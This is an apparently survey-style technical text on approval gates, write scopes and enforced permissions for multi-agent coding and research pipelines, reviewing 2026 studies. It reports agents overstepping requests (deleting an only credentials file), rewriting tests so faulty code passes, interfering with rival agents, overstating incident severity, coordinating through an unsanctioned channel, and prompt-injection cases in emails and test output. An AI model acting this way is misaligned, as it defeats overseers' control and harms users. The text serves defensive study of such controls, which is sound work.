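A system that asks a person to approve every action would take up too much of their day. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a service where scientists and agents build computing jobs and run them on shared machines. The service has three levels of autonomy. At "assist", the agent only proposes changes. At "approve", the default, it makes some changes itself and asks about others. At "autopilot", it acts without asking, but Thareja and colleagues have not yet moved any kind of action to that level.

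By default, the agent can read logs and documentation and edit files in the user's workflow and data folders without approval. Writing anywhere else in the user's home directory needs approval, because the agent could otherwise edit its own configuration and change its permissions. Submitting a job to the shared machines always needs approval, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. The person therefore decides just before the agent uses shared resources, after it has had a chance to experiment.

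In one case, an agent repaired a workflow that reconstructs the Event Horizon Telescope's images of the black hole M87. Two runs had failed because three of the four software packages they needed were missing. The agent rebuilt the packages with the user's approval and resubmitted the job. All 55 parts finished within an hour of the first failure, so approval need not cause long delays when the person is already working on the problem. But the developers chose this case themselves and did not compare it with a run under another setting. They plan to let the agent do more without approval once they have evidence of which actions succeed without correction. The system now asks users whether the agent's suggestion fixed a failed run, but it had collected no answers when the developers wrote their paper.

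L3M instead bases review on whether an action can do lasting damage. An action goes ahead without review if the system can undo it or if a person has already limited where it can reach. For example, L3M saves the old version of a file before an edit, and it lets an agent fetch pages only from approved sites. Shell commands can do almost anything on a computer and meet neither condition, so they go to review.

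Agents solve fewer tasks when they avoid review altogether. On 37 command-line tasks with Claude Opus 5, agents that could use only the unreviewed tools solved 27.0% within three attempts, compared with 41.7% when they also had a shell. Unreviewed tools can also cause harm, because an agent can still use them to send private text to an approved site, which can't be undone.

### Approving research claims

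Jha and colleagues describe eight gates for writing a scientific paper with language models. The person responsible for the manuscript approves its scope, literature, methods, evidence, claims, individual sections and final release. At the remaining gate, that person accepts or overrides a reviewing model's advice. Each gate has conditions that block approval. For example, the person cannot approve the evidence while any number lacks a traceable source.

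At the claims gate, a model splits the draft into claims and labels each one as a supported fact, an inference, an assumption or a gap still to fill. It links each claim to a source, such as a citation, a data file or a log. The person then corrects the labels and accepts or rejects the claims. Any later edit that turns an assumption into a fact must go through the gate again, which applies the version rule to prose.

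The design resembles Song's rule that an agent may not pass on a hypothesis as a fact, with a person deciding the doubtful cases. It relies on instructions and the owner's discipline, because no separate software yet enforces the gates. Jha and colleagues use the writing of their own paper as a worked example of the process, not a test of it.

In their main experiment, two models, gpt-4o-mini and gpt-5.2, wrote 90 literature review drafts from four real papers. The drafts also had to include citations on two subtopics that none of the papers covered. With an ordinary prompt, up to 25% of the citations were fabricated. None were fabricated when rules restricted citations to the supplied papers and required a visible placeholder for any gap. Jha and colleagues call this second condition "gated", but no person approved anything in it. The result therefore supports clear drafting rules but leaves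 the value of the eight human gates untested.

### People who approve without reading

The obvious objection to all these gates is that people stop reading the requests. Someone who has approved fifty requests without trouble will probably look less closely at the next one. An approval given out of habit adds delay without protection, and it can do harm if later agents treat it as proof that somebody checked the work. None of the evaluations above measured how often people approved requests or how long they spent on them, so the results don't directly show whether people stopped reading.

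A high approval rate would not prove it either. If 2% of requests deserve refusal, a perfect reader approves 98% and a person who reads nothing approves 100%. Over 50 requests, the expected difference is one refusal. For a better measurement, an engineer could plant requests that a careful person should refuse, such as the specification with the wrong unit, and count how many the approvers accept. Wu and colleagues used this method on software tests.

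One response is to ask for approval less often. When an L3M agent proposes a shell command, a second model reviews it. The agent can then defend the command, withdraw it or choose another way to do the work. The system asks a person only if the two models still disagree after a short exchange.

In the tests on command-line tasks, 2.4% of reviewed commands reached that point. Judging by the added model calls, each successful run had about 20 reviewed commands, so a person would have answered about one question every two runs instead of 20 per run. The reviews roughly doubled the number of model calls in successful runs, while the share of tasks solved hardly changed.

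These figures show how much of the person's attention was saved, but not whether the right questions reached them. The reviewing model eventually judged about 90% of the commands safe, but Eisenach and colleagues did not report how many of those judgments were correct. If both models overlook the same danger, they agree and the person is not asked. The tests also used preset answers instead of a real person's, so they do not show whether people pay more attention when requests are rare.

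Another response is to limit the damage that a careless approval can do. Jing's test assumed that the approver accepts everything, and the sandbox still cut permitted attacks from 30.8% to 7.7%. However, the test did not cover requests to leave the sandbox, and Jing warns that an agent may persuade a person to grant it wider access.

The request can also make careful reading easier. L3M shows the person the proposed command, the agent's reason for it and the reviewer's verdict. But the agent writes that reason itself and may omit a fact the person needs, so the request should also include material from the original source. In the rate-limit example, a request to approve the specification could show "Customer asked for 100 requests per minute" next to "Specification says 100 requests per second". A person can compare those lines in a few seconds, but might easily miss the same error on page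 six of a plan.

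## Dividing write access among agents

A gate that compares an agent's work with a reference is of little use if the agent can also rewrite the reference. Write scopes prevent this by letting each agent change only the artefacts assigned to it.

A pipeline's write permissions are a set W of triples (agent, action, artefact), where the action is create, change or delete. An agent may act on an artefact only if the matching triple is in W. For example, W might contain (coder, change, `src/limiter.py`) but not (coder, change, `tests/test_limiter.py`). An agent's write scope is the set of triples in W that name that agent. Agents also create new files, whose names may not be known in advance, so W usually includes patterns, such as every path under `src/`.

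The rate-limit pipeline could have these permissions:

| Artefact | Planner | Coder | Tester | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's request | None | None | None | None |
| Specification | Create, change | None | None | None |
| Source files | None | Create, change, delete | None | None |
| Tests | None | None | Create, change, delete | None |
| Test results | None | None | None | None |
| Verdict | None | None | None | Create |

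In the table, no agent may write both of the artefacts that a gate compares. The program that runs the tests records the results, so no agent needs to write them. The reviewer can add a new verdict but cannot change an old one, so earlier rejections stay on record. The table limits only write access, and the coder may still read the specification and the tests.

### Producing and judging

Suppose the specification correctly sets the limit per minute, but the coder builds a counter that resets every second. A test sends 60 calls in one second and 60 in the next, and it fails because the service accepts all 120. A coder with write access to the tests could change the test to send all 120 calls in one second. The faulty counter would then refuse the last 20, and the test would pass. The table doesn't give the coder that access, so it has to repair the counter or report that it thinks the test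 is wrong.

If a reviewer with write access finds a fault and fixes it, the reviewer then approves a version that is partly its own work, and no other agent has checked the fix. Without write access, the reviewer has to reject the code and describe the fault, and the coder's new version goes through testing and review again. This extra round is useful even for a one-line correction, which can also be wrong.

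Song applies the same principle to software that improves agents automatically. This software is not allowed to change the acceptance criteria used to score it. *Fluid Structure, Rigid Record* (Zhu, 2026) extends the principle to a whole organisation of agents, in which three groups have different powers.

| Group | May write | May not do |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Files in a temporary workspace | Approve its own output or write directly to permanent records |
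| Review | Decisions to approve, reject, publish or roll back work | Open a case by itself, widen its own authority or erase history |
| Supervision | Evidence, warnings and orders to halt a task | Approve work or rewrite what it inspects |

A supervisor can stop a task but cannot choose what replaces it, so raising an alarm gives it no control over the result. Zhu has built a prototype but run only small tests, so the argument for this design is not backed by evidence of better results.

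None of these divisions would stop the planner from writing "100 requests per second", because W limits which artefacts an agent may change, not what it puts in them.

### Scopes for a role, a task or a step

An engineer can define a scope once for each role, or software can narrow it for each task or each step. The coder's scope might look like this:

| Basis | What the coder may write | Main weakness |
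|---|---|---|
| Role | Everything under `src/`, in every job | Leaves source files open that have nothing to do with the job |
| Task | `src/limiter.py`, for this job | May omit a file that the job turns out to need |
| Step | `src/limiter.py` while it builds the limiter, and nothing afterwards | May end before the work is really finished |

The three scopes can be nested, with each step's scope inside the task's and the task's inside the role's. A task scope cannot replace the division by role. If all four agents share one list of files for the job, that list must include both the source and the tests, and the coder can again edit both.

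### Passing permissions to another agent

An orchestrator that starts other agents also has to give them permissions. Under Song's rule, a sub-agent may do only what both its parent and the original requester may do:

W(sub-agent) ⊆ W(parent) ∩ W(requester)

Software outside the agents calculates this at every handoff, so a delegating agent cannot simply claim that a permission exists.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) describes what can happen without such a rule. A user asks an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One email contains text asking for a payment, and the orchestrator passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the job was read-only. The finance agent has valid credentials, so the payment goes through. Security researchers would call the finance agent a confused deputy, a program that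 uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. If the user is normally allowed to make payments, checking the user's general authority would not catch the error, so the limit has to be what the user delegated for this task.

Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, built a system called CapScope that calculates such limits for coding agents. Each permission pairs a type of action (read, write or run a command) with the paths or commands it covers. The system works as follows:

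1. Before any agent opens a file, a language model reads the user's request and the names of the project's files. It predicts which permissions the whole task will need.
2. Ordinary software checks the prediction and fixes it as a ceiling for the task. Text that the agents read later cannot raise this ceiling.
3. When the orchestrator delegates a subtask, it names the sub-agent's role and proposes permissions. Software adds any that the role needs and the proposal omitted, then drops everything above the ceiling.
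4. Software checks each tool call against the permissions of the agent that made it.

Suppose the task is to fix failing login tests. The permission ceiling allows agents to write under `src/`, but only the agent that patches the code receives that permission. Another agent can read and run the tests. If the test output contains a planted instruction to replace a security key in `src/auth/keys.py`, that agent may try to follow it, but the software blocks the write.

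CapScope departs from the strict delegation rule by letting an orchestrator grant write permissions it doesn't have, because the task's ceiling limits what it can grant. This helps separate roles, since the orchestrator would otherwise need permission to edit every file that any of its sub-agents edits.

Bouras and colleagues tested the system on five small Python projects, each with one bug. They planted an instruction in one of five places, such as the project's documentation or the test output. The instruction asked for an action that looked ordinary but had nothing to do with the repair, such as running one of the project's own scripts. They tested each combination three times under each of four sets of permissions, for a total of 300 runs, all on the model qwen3.5-flash.

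| Permissions | Planted action carried out | Bug repaired | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One task scope shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope, separate scope for each agent | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

Narrowing permissions to the task prevented some of the planted actions, and dividing those permissions among the agents prevented most of the rest. Under CapScope, the agents were still misled into attempting the planted action in 34 runs. They tried more than once in 27 of those runs, which probably explains part of the extra time. Five runs reached the 15-minute limit, but the median time was 208 seconds.

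All three actions that got through came from an instruction file that the orchestrator loads automatically. Bouras and colleagues say this can happen because a grant is wider than the subtask needs or because the planted text influences which permissions the orchestrator requests for a sub-agent. The ceiling limits the damage in either case, but a request below it is not necessarily sensible.

The experiment measured deliberate attacks, so it does not show how often a coder would rewrite a test on its own initiative. It is still relevant to ordinary errors, because the software blocks any write outside the agent's scope, whatever the cause.

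### Ending a permission with its subtask

An agent can keep a permission after the reason for it has gone. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives the example of an agent that adds a timeout setting to `src/api.py` and then has to carry it through to `src/serialization.py`. The agent starts with access to the first file and its test. When it reaches the second file, it requests access. A system called PORTICO grants the request because a contract written before the run allows it, then withdraws the permission once the relevant tests pass. Any later edit to that file would be either a mistake or new work that needs its own justification.

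The permission is a temporary handle that the agent must use for each read or write. The handle stops working when the subtask ends, even if the agent remembers the file's name. An agent cannot extend or end a permission by claiming that its subtask is unfinished or complete, because PORTICO relies on events it can observe independently, such as the result of a test it started itself. Zhu's design adds time limits and budgets, which would end a permission even if the tests never passed.

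Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. In ten runs that tried to read a file again after the subtask, PORTICO refused every attempt and the other version allowed every one. PORTICO also blocked all six scripted attempts to write with an old handle, while the other version allowed all six. These tests confirm that withdrawal works as designed, but they don't measure how often agents misuse old permissions, because each test was set up to produce an attempt.

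The drawback was clearer when the model Qwen3-Coder 30B attempted 37 coding tasks five times each. Many of the tasks needed a file outside the starting scope.

| Permissions | Tasks completed | Runs that stayed within the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed general list for the whole run | 97% | 92% |
| Starting scope only | 21% | 100% |
| Starting scope with temporary grants (PORTICO) | 87% | 100% |

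The 100% figures were nearly guaranteed, since the same contract defined both the agents' limits and how they were scored. The completion rates are more informative. Most tasks were impossible when agents had a narrow scope and no way to extend it, but temporary grants of access recovered most of the lost work.

Withdrawing permissions can also stop work too soon. In a supplementary test on real Python projects, PORTICO completed 31 of 42 combinations of task and model, while the version that never withdrew permissions completed all 42. Santos-Grueiro attributes the gap to contracts that ended permissions early or gave no way to renew them, and to agents that did not ask again. Closing a subtask when one focused test passes is therefore risky if a wider set of tests still has to run.

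### Whether every task can have its own scope

Companies usually give employees permissions by role, because changing them for each task would take too much time. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) argues that this reason does not apply to agents. An agent's task arrives as text, so a classifier can read it and predict which permissions the agent will need when the work is assigned.

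The opposing view is that an organisation cannot reissue permissions for every task at scale. Fast software can handle the paperwork, but Surapani and colleagues identify two remaining difficulties. It is often unclear exactly what a task includes, and a manipulated request can make it seem to include more. And if people have to authorise agents too often, they tire of it and start giving broad, lasting approvals.

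Noyan tested the idea on 600 synthetic requests to a fictional company with six departments. Each request needed some of 15 permissions, such as reading a database or sending an email outside the company. Noyan trained a small language model, RoBERTa-large, on 500 of the requests and gave Claude Haiku 4.5 only six examples. Both models then predicted which permissions the remaining 100 requests needed.

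| Model | Tasks given an unnecessary permission | Tasks denied a necessary one |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 23% | 21% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 11% |

Before the experiment, Noyan set a standard for practical use: fewer than 10% of tasks could lack a necessary permission, and on average at least 90% of the permissions granted had to be necessary. Neither model met both conditions at any setting. Making RoBERTa-large stricter raised the average share of granted permissions that were necessary to 94%, but 27% of tasks then lacked a permission they needed.

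Noyan also calculated how much risk each method removed compared with giving every agent all 15 permissions, weighting each permission by how dangerous it is. Role limits removed 27.9% of the risk, and adding the classifier raised this to 84.4%. The comparison favours task scopes, but it also counts the removal of permissions that a task needed as a reduction in risk, so a system that refused every permission would score 100%. With role limits and the classifier combined, 23% of tasks lacked a necessary permission.

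At these error rates, a company that gives its agents 1,000 tasks a day would have about 210 blocked tasks a day with RoBERTa-large or 110 with Haiku. Software can issue permissions quickly enough, but a person or another system still has to resolve the refusals. If people do this, they are likely to develop the approval fatigue that Surapani and colleagues describe.

CapScope did better at a similar prediction, losing only two of its 75 repairs because the ceiling omitted a necessary write permission. However, its projects were small and had one bug each, so the right files were probably easy to guess. The evidence so far supports using a role's scope as a firm outer limit and a predicted task scope inside it, provided that wrong predictions are easy to correct. The outer limit also matters because a malicious request could cause the classifier to grant more access, and Noyan tested only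 legitimate requests.

### Giving each file a role

In software maintenance, a task scope has to name individual files, and the request may not mention all of them. Eun, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance*, tested "Boundary Contracts", which give files one of four roles for a particular task:

- **Editable:** the agent may change the file.
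- **Inspect-only:** the agent may read the file for information but should leave it unchanged.
- **Required:** the finished change is expected to involve the file, as with a test that the request does not mention.
- **Protected:** the agent should not change the file.

The "required" role makes an edit mandatory, whereas a write scope only permits one. A separate agent drafts each contract without including the solution. It works from prepared notes about which files usually change together and what rules apply to common types of change.

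The pilot ran 40 maintenance tasks of eight types on one company's system of more than 2,900 Java and XML files. The same Codex-based agent attempted each task once with a contract and once without. Because a contract might help merely by showing the agent where to look, Eun and colleagues also separately analyzed the 21 tasks in which both attempts changed at least one file in common.

| Measure | All 40 tasks: without | All 40 tasks: with | 21 tasks: without | 21 tasks: with |
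|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary edits | 56 | 22 | 29 | 9 |
| Required behaviour present | 43% | 67% | 67% | 75% |
| Blocking defects | 52 | 26 | 19 | 11 |
| Fully acceptable changes | 9 | 18 | 7 | 11 |

Five of the nine additional acceptable changes came from the 19 tasks in which the two attempts changed no files in common, so finding the right files probably explains much of the benefit. It explains less of the fall in unnecessary edits from 29 to 9, which suggests that the roles also discouraged the agent from changing too much once it had found the right area. But the 21 tasks are not a clean test of this, because they were selected by what the agents did and the attempts could still differ in every other file.

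The study is small, with one run per condition, and the assessors judged the changes without running the full test suite. A language model drafted the assessments and a person corrected them. The contracts were advisory, so the results show the effect of telling an agent its scope, not of blocking edits outside it.

### When the fix lies outside the scope

Some attempts in the pilot failed because the contract was too narrow. The rate limiter could run into a similar problem if the coder may write only `src/limiter.py` but the limit belongs in `src/settings.py`. The coder might give up, or it might put a second copy of the setting in the file it can edit. The second copy is harder to notice, because the tests would pass until somebody changed one copy and not the other.

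Whether to include a doubtful file depends on the cost of a refusal. Let q be the chance that the task needs the file and C the cost of refusing access when it does. Let m be the chance that the agent would damage the file if it had access, and L the resulting loss. It is better to leave the file out when

m·L > q·C

Suppose the coder has a 5% chance of needing the settings file, and giving it access creates a 1% chance of $50 in damage. Access then costs an expected $0.50 per job. If the coder can request access when needed and each request costs $2 to handle, leaving the file out costs only $0.10 per job. If a refusal instead ends the job and wastes $40 of work, leaving the file out costs $2 per job, and the coder should have access from the start. Narrow scopes are therefore worthwhile only if the pipeline has a cheap way to extend them, which is consistent with the gap between 21% and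 87% in the PORTICO test.

Eun and colleagues consider three responses to an agent that thinks its scope is too narrow. The pipeline could forbid edits outside the scope, let the agent request an extension from a person or another agent, or let the agent extend its own scope and record why. The last option is the fastest, but it replaces the limit with a record of the agent's reasons.

The orchestrator also shouldn't extend an agent's write access to a file that belongs to another role. If the coder needs the settings file, the orchestrator can widen the task scope, because the coder is responsible for source files. If the coder finds a mistake in a test, the orchestrator should send the evidence to the tester, since giving the coder access would undo the separation between them. CapScope failed two repairs because the agent running the tests proposed the correct edit, but the pipeline never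 passed it to the agent with permission to make it.

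## Enforcing a write scope

A permission table has no effect until someone turns it into a limit on what agents do. In the rate-limit pipeline, the coder may not change `tests/test_limiter.py`. An engineer can put that rule in the coder's instructions, which is an advisory limit because the coder can ignore it. The engineer can also create an enforced limit by having software outside the coder block the edit. Limits can apply at several points, from the coder's first instructions to when its work is merged with everyone else's.

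| Where the limit applies | When it acts | What it sees | What lies outside its view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | While the agent decides | Nothing, since it is only text for the agent to read | Everything the agent does |
| List of tools | Before the run | Which tools the agent has | What the agent does with those tools |
| Check before each tool call | Before each action | The agent, the tool and the target named in the call | Effects that the call does not reveal |
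| Operating system or credentials | During the action | Each attempt to open a file or use a service | The reason for the action, and the agent's role if several agents share an account |
| Comparison of files | After the run | Every lasting change in the folders compared | Reading, changes elsewhere, and which agent made a change |
| Rule for merging | Before other agents receive the work | Every changed file in the proposed merge | Effects outside the repository |

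The last two limits catch a change however the agent made it, but they waste more work. Suppose the coder has its own copy of the repository and edits the test there so that a faulty counter passes. A merge rule keeps the edited test away from the other agents, but by then the coder has finished the job on a false result. Refusing the edit when the coder attempts it alerts the coder while it can still repair the counter.

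An enforced limit must also be one that the agent cannot change. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) adopts a three-way distinction from Consort, a framework for software agents. The categories are persuasion, meaning instructions that a model may ignore; strong plans followed by a trusted build; and controls that the agent cannot edit. A permission file that the agent can rewrite is in practice only persuasion.

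### What a written limit achieves

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often coding agents go beyond a harmless request. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and one is the only copy of the credentials for a live system. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted all five when running on Sonnet 4.6.

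An action is overeager under their definition if the request does not authorise it, even by implication, and it either changes something or reads a file that the scenario marks as sensitive. A program determines this from a log of the agent's commands and tool calls and from snapshots of the files before and after the run.

The main test used 76 scenarios in two versions, identical except that one included a statement of the agent's scope. The table gives the share of Claude Code's runs that contained an overeager action.

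| Model | With scope statement | Without |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

The statement clearly helped, but it did not guarantee compliance. Zero oversteps in 76 runs is compatible with a true rate of nearly 5%, and the other two models each overstepped in three runs despite the statement.

The effect is probably smaller in general. Qu and colleagues chose the 76 scenarios by hand and treat the difference as an upper bound. In a larger set of 500 scenarios, software also varied the wording, files, distractions and kinds of trap, and the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6. Results on the small set also varied with the random seed. Without the statement, MiniMax-M2.7 overstepped in 21.1% of runs with one seed and 6.6% with another.

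Qu and colleagues conclude that a benchmark should not state the scope in the prompt, because doing so would test whether an agent follows the text rather than whether it can work out the boundary. In a pipeline, the agent only needs to follow the text. An orchestrator should therefore state the scope in every task, even when software enforces it, since an agent told its limits will probably waste fewer attempts on actions the software refuses.

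The software around the model made a larger difference than the choice of model. These are the rates on the 500 scenarios.

| Agent software | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

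Qu and colleagues attribute OpenHands's low rates to its practice of asking before it continues. OpenHands completed slightly more tasks than the others, so its restraint did not visibly reduce completion, although its figures leave out runs that timed out. The four products also differ in their instructions and tools, so asking may not explain the whole gap.

The tests ran with permission checks switched off, so the rates show what agents tend to do when nothing stops them, not what they do under each product's usual safeguards. The rates may also be somewhat too high. When a person rechecked 50 runs, about a quarter of those the program had flagged were acceptable, all in one type of scenario.

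### Limits on a loop

Dhruv, Knobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering*, compared advisory and enforced limits on the same job, translating the particle-physics program MCFM from Fortran to C++. An author agent translated files and a reviewer agent checked them, for up to five rounds. The author agent could make up to 30 model calls per round.

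They ran this loop on two systems. CodeScribe, their own orchestrator, counts calls, stops the agent at the limit and blocks edits to protected files. In Claude Code, they wrote the rules into the prompts and gave the agents an unrestricted shell. No agent exceeded its limit in the eight CodeScribe runs. In the three Claude Code runs, author agents often exceeded theirs, and one reached 67 calls. The results with Opus 5 were as follows.

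| Measure | Enforced limits (3 runs) | Limits in the prompt (2 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Files translated | 12–15 | 13–15 |
| Cost per file | $0.95–1.07 | $1.18–1.88 |
| Minutes per file | 2.9–3.1 | 4.6–6.3 |

The difference in cost may have causes other than enforcement. CodeScribe also controls which text the model's provider caches, which affects the price, and the cheaper of the two prompt-only runs had notes from an earlier run.

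The overruns are harder to dismiss, but they concern a limit that an agent has to keep count of. A write scope only requires the agent to recognise a file's name, so agents may follow a written scope more reliably than a written cap. The tests by Qu and colleagues also suggest this, at least for short tasks.

Every refused call used up one of the agent's 30 calls. Sonnet 5, a cheaper model, used many of its calls on retries. In each of two CodeScribe runs with enforcement, it translated only three files, at about $2 per file, twice as much as Opus 5. With the write limits in the prompt instead, it also translated three files, at $1.12 per file, but that was a single run that finished only one of five rounds.

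CodeScribe reduces this waste by returning an error message with each refusal. After several failures in a row, it also tells the agent to report a blocker instead of continuing.

### Overstepping a role

Many multi-agent systems also rely on prompts to keep agents in separate roles. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your Own Role*, count an agent as overstepping when it does work that belongs to another role, such as a reviewer that rewrites the code. They ran ChatDev on the model Qwen2.5-7B and MetaGPT on Llama-3.1-8B, with tasks from a set of 1,200 software requirements. They compared several remedies by the share of tasks in which at least one agent overstepped.

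| Remedy | ChatDev | MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Role prompts alone | 42.7% | 25.3% |
| Examples of right and wrong behaviour in the prompt | 25.9% | 18.8% |
| A judge model that rejects responses outside the role | 15.3% | 15.3% |
| Fine-tuning the model on well-behaved runs | 11.5% | 19.3% |
| Steering the model's activations | 7.8% | 7.8% |

Steering, the method that Yang and colleagues propose, changes the numbers inside the model while it writes. For each role, they run the model on the same tasks with and without the role's instructions and average the difference in its internal activations at one layer. This gives a direction v. A small classifier reads the current activation h and estimates the probability p that the agent is overstepping. At each step, software replaces h with

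h + αpv

where α sets the overall strength, so the correction grows with the risk. The method requires access to the model's internals, which rules out models that are available only through a provider's interface.

Both models are small, and larger models overstepped less often in ChatDev, so the rates probably overstate the problem for current large models. In one ChatDev comparison, tasks with overstepping had quality scores about 21% lower and took 86% longer. Some of that gap may arise because difficult tasks cause both overstepping and poor results.

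None of the remedies enforces an agent's role. Even with steering, an agent overstepped its role in about one task in thirteen. A write scope would prevent only some of these cases, since a reviewer can still write replacement code in its comments, but the scope would keep that code out of the source files until the coder adopted it.

### Checking each action

A check before each tool call can compare the agent's assignment with what the call would change. In *Permitted but Unauthorized*, Kanchi (2026) distinguishes the actions a platform permits an agent to take from the smaller set assigned to it. A violation is an action that is permitted but not assigned, and that changes something. Role-based permissions usually allow an agent to do more than it has been assigned.

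Kanchi puts two agents on a shared system and gives each its own task. In one simulation they prepare software releases, and in the other they handle security incidents that compete for the same escalation slot. Each agent can technically interfere with the other's task. In the competitive version, each agent's reward depends on doing better than the other.

The first experiment tested how the way an action is presented to an agent affects whether the agent takes it. The agent had the tool for interfering throughout, and only what it was told about the tool changed. The table shows the number of release episodes, out of 52, in which a competing agent interfered.

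| Information about the action | GLM-5 | Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not listed among the options | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Listed | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Listed with its payoff | 18 | 52 | 48 |

An orchestrator should therefore not offer an agent options outside its scope. Leaving them out is still only advisory. In a smaller test with the security incidents, GLM-5 interfered in one of ten episodes even though interfering was not a listed option.

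Kanchi then tested two defences in the incident simulation. The first is a program that blocks any action on the other agent's task. The second is a smaller model that reads the proposed action and the assignments, then allows or denies the action. Each cell below covers 40 episodes. The first number is how many had interference, and the second is how many had the other agent miss a deadline it could have met.

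| Defence | DeepSeek V3.2 | Sonnet 4.5 | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24, then 14 | 27, then 15 | 3, then 0 |
| Program | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 |
| Judge model | 0, then 0 | 0, then 1 | 0, then 0 |

The program was almost certain to block every violation, because it refuses exactly the actions that Kanchi counts as violations. The judge could have missed some, but it also blocked them all and, by the main definition, blocked no legitimate actions. It needed 10 to 30 model calls per episode, while the program needed none, so the program is the better choice when assignments are as clear as they were here.

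The fall in missed deadlines is the more useful result, since it measures harm to the other agent. The remaining harm came from actions the agents were allowed to take. An agent could overstate the severity of its own incident to gain priority, which in one episode made the other agent miss its deadline. Neither defence could detect this, because the agent was acting on its own task. A write scope would not stop the planner's wrong unit for the same reason.

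Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, never interfered in 100 episodes. This suggests that some current models are much less inclined to interfere, but it is weak support for relying on them. Each condition had only 10 or 20 episodes per model, and zero interferences in ten episodes is compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%. Twenty of the 100 episodes came from the condition in which the action was unlisted, where older models almost never interfered either. Kanchi adds that Opus 5.5 may have recognised the situation as a test.

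The models' reasons for refusing are a bigger concern for pipelines. About 88% of the refusals mentioned harm or fairness, and only about 28% mentioned whose task it was. A coding agent that respects boundaries mainly to avoid harm might still correct an apparent mistake in a test, because it would have no reason to think the edit harms anyone.

### What a limit leaves possible

An agent that loses one editing tool may still be able to make the same changes by other means. In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) therefore judge a configuration by the outcomes that remain possible. They listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the workspace, and examined 13 configurations of Codex, OpenCode and Gemini CLI. For each outcome, they identified the smallest group of participants (the user, the agent or a reviewing model) that could cause it.

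They summarise each configuration by the share of the 599 outcomes that are possible at all and the average number of participants that a possible outcome requires. That average is 1 if the agent can do everything alone.

OpenCode has a "Build" mode for writing code and a "Plan" mode in which the main agent may not use the ordinary editing tool. The same 537 outcomes were possible in both modes, and each required only one participant. Gemini CLI's "Plan" mode has a similar purpose but gave much more protection, reducing the number of possible outcomes from 552 to 76.

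Codex shows why both numbers matter. Requiring the agent to ask for approval barely reduced the number of possible outcomes, from 599 with full access to 597. But 279 of those 597 required a second participant, either the user or a reviewing model, while with full access the agent could bring about all 599 alone.

Adding a second agent raises the number of participants required for an outcome only if the outcome cannot happen without that agent's consent. A second agent with the same powers as the first can also act alone, so it adds no such check. In Gemini CLI's default mode, a compulsory review by another model raised the average number required from 1.857 to 2.837 without changing which outcomes were possible.

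These figures describe what a configuration allows, not how often agents do it. They also depend on which outcomes Chen and colleagues chose to list. An engineer can test a single pipeline the same way with a much shorter list of forbidden outcomes. For the coder, one would be "a test file has changed". The engineer tries to bring about each outcome in a disposable copy of the project, using every tool the coder has, and repeats the test whenever a tool or setting changes.

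Isolation between agents needs a similar test, because METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had coordinated an attack through an unsanctioned shared message board.

### Settings in current coding tools

Most products offer some way to limit an agent. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 systems in April 2026. Sixteen let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, 15 could ask for approval during a run, and 14 accepted written policies.

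Some of those policies are only advisory, because they are instructions in ordinary language that the agent has to interpret and obey. Claude Code reads them from a file called `CLAUDE.md`, and Cursor, another coding tool, reads them from `.cursorrules`. Wang and colleagues also warn that boundaries tend to widen, because users click "always allow" and the products have no systematic way to narrow the scope again.

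Claude Code also enforces rules. According to Anthropic's documentation, allow rules let a tool run without approval, ask rules require confirmation, and deny rules block the tool. The software checks deny rules first. Anthropic's guide for developers says that a deny rule holds even in the mode that skips permission prompts, or when a hook (a check that runs before the tool call) has allowed the action.

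A second layer, the sandbox, uses the operating system to limit shell commands. A University of Vermont guide describes what each of the two layers does.

| Control | What it covers | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Permission rules | The built-in tools for reading, searching and editing files, and every other tool at the moment it starts | Claude Code, before the tool runs |
| Sandbox | Shell commands and every program they start | The operating system, while they run |

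To protect the test folder from the coder, an engineer therefore needs matching entries in both layers and has to make sure the sandbox is running. Anthropic's sandbox guide says it works on macOS, Linux and a Linux environment inside Windows, but not on Windows directly. A missing sandbox causes a hard failure only if somebody has turned on that setting, which Anthropic intends for organisations that use the sandbox as a security gate.

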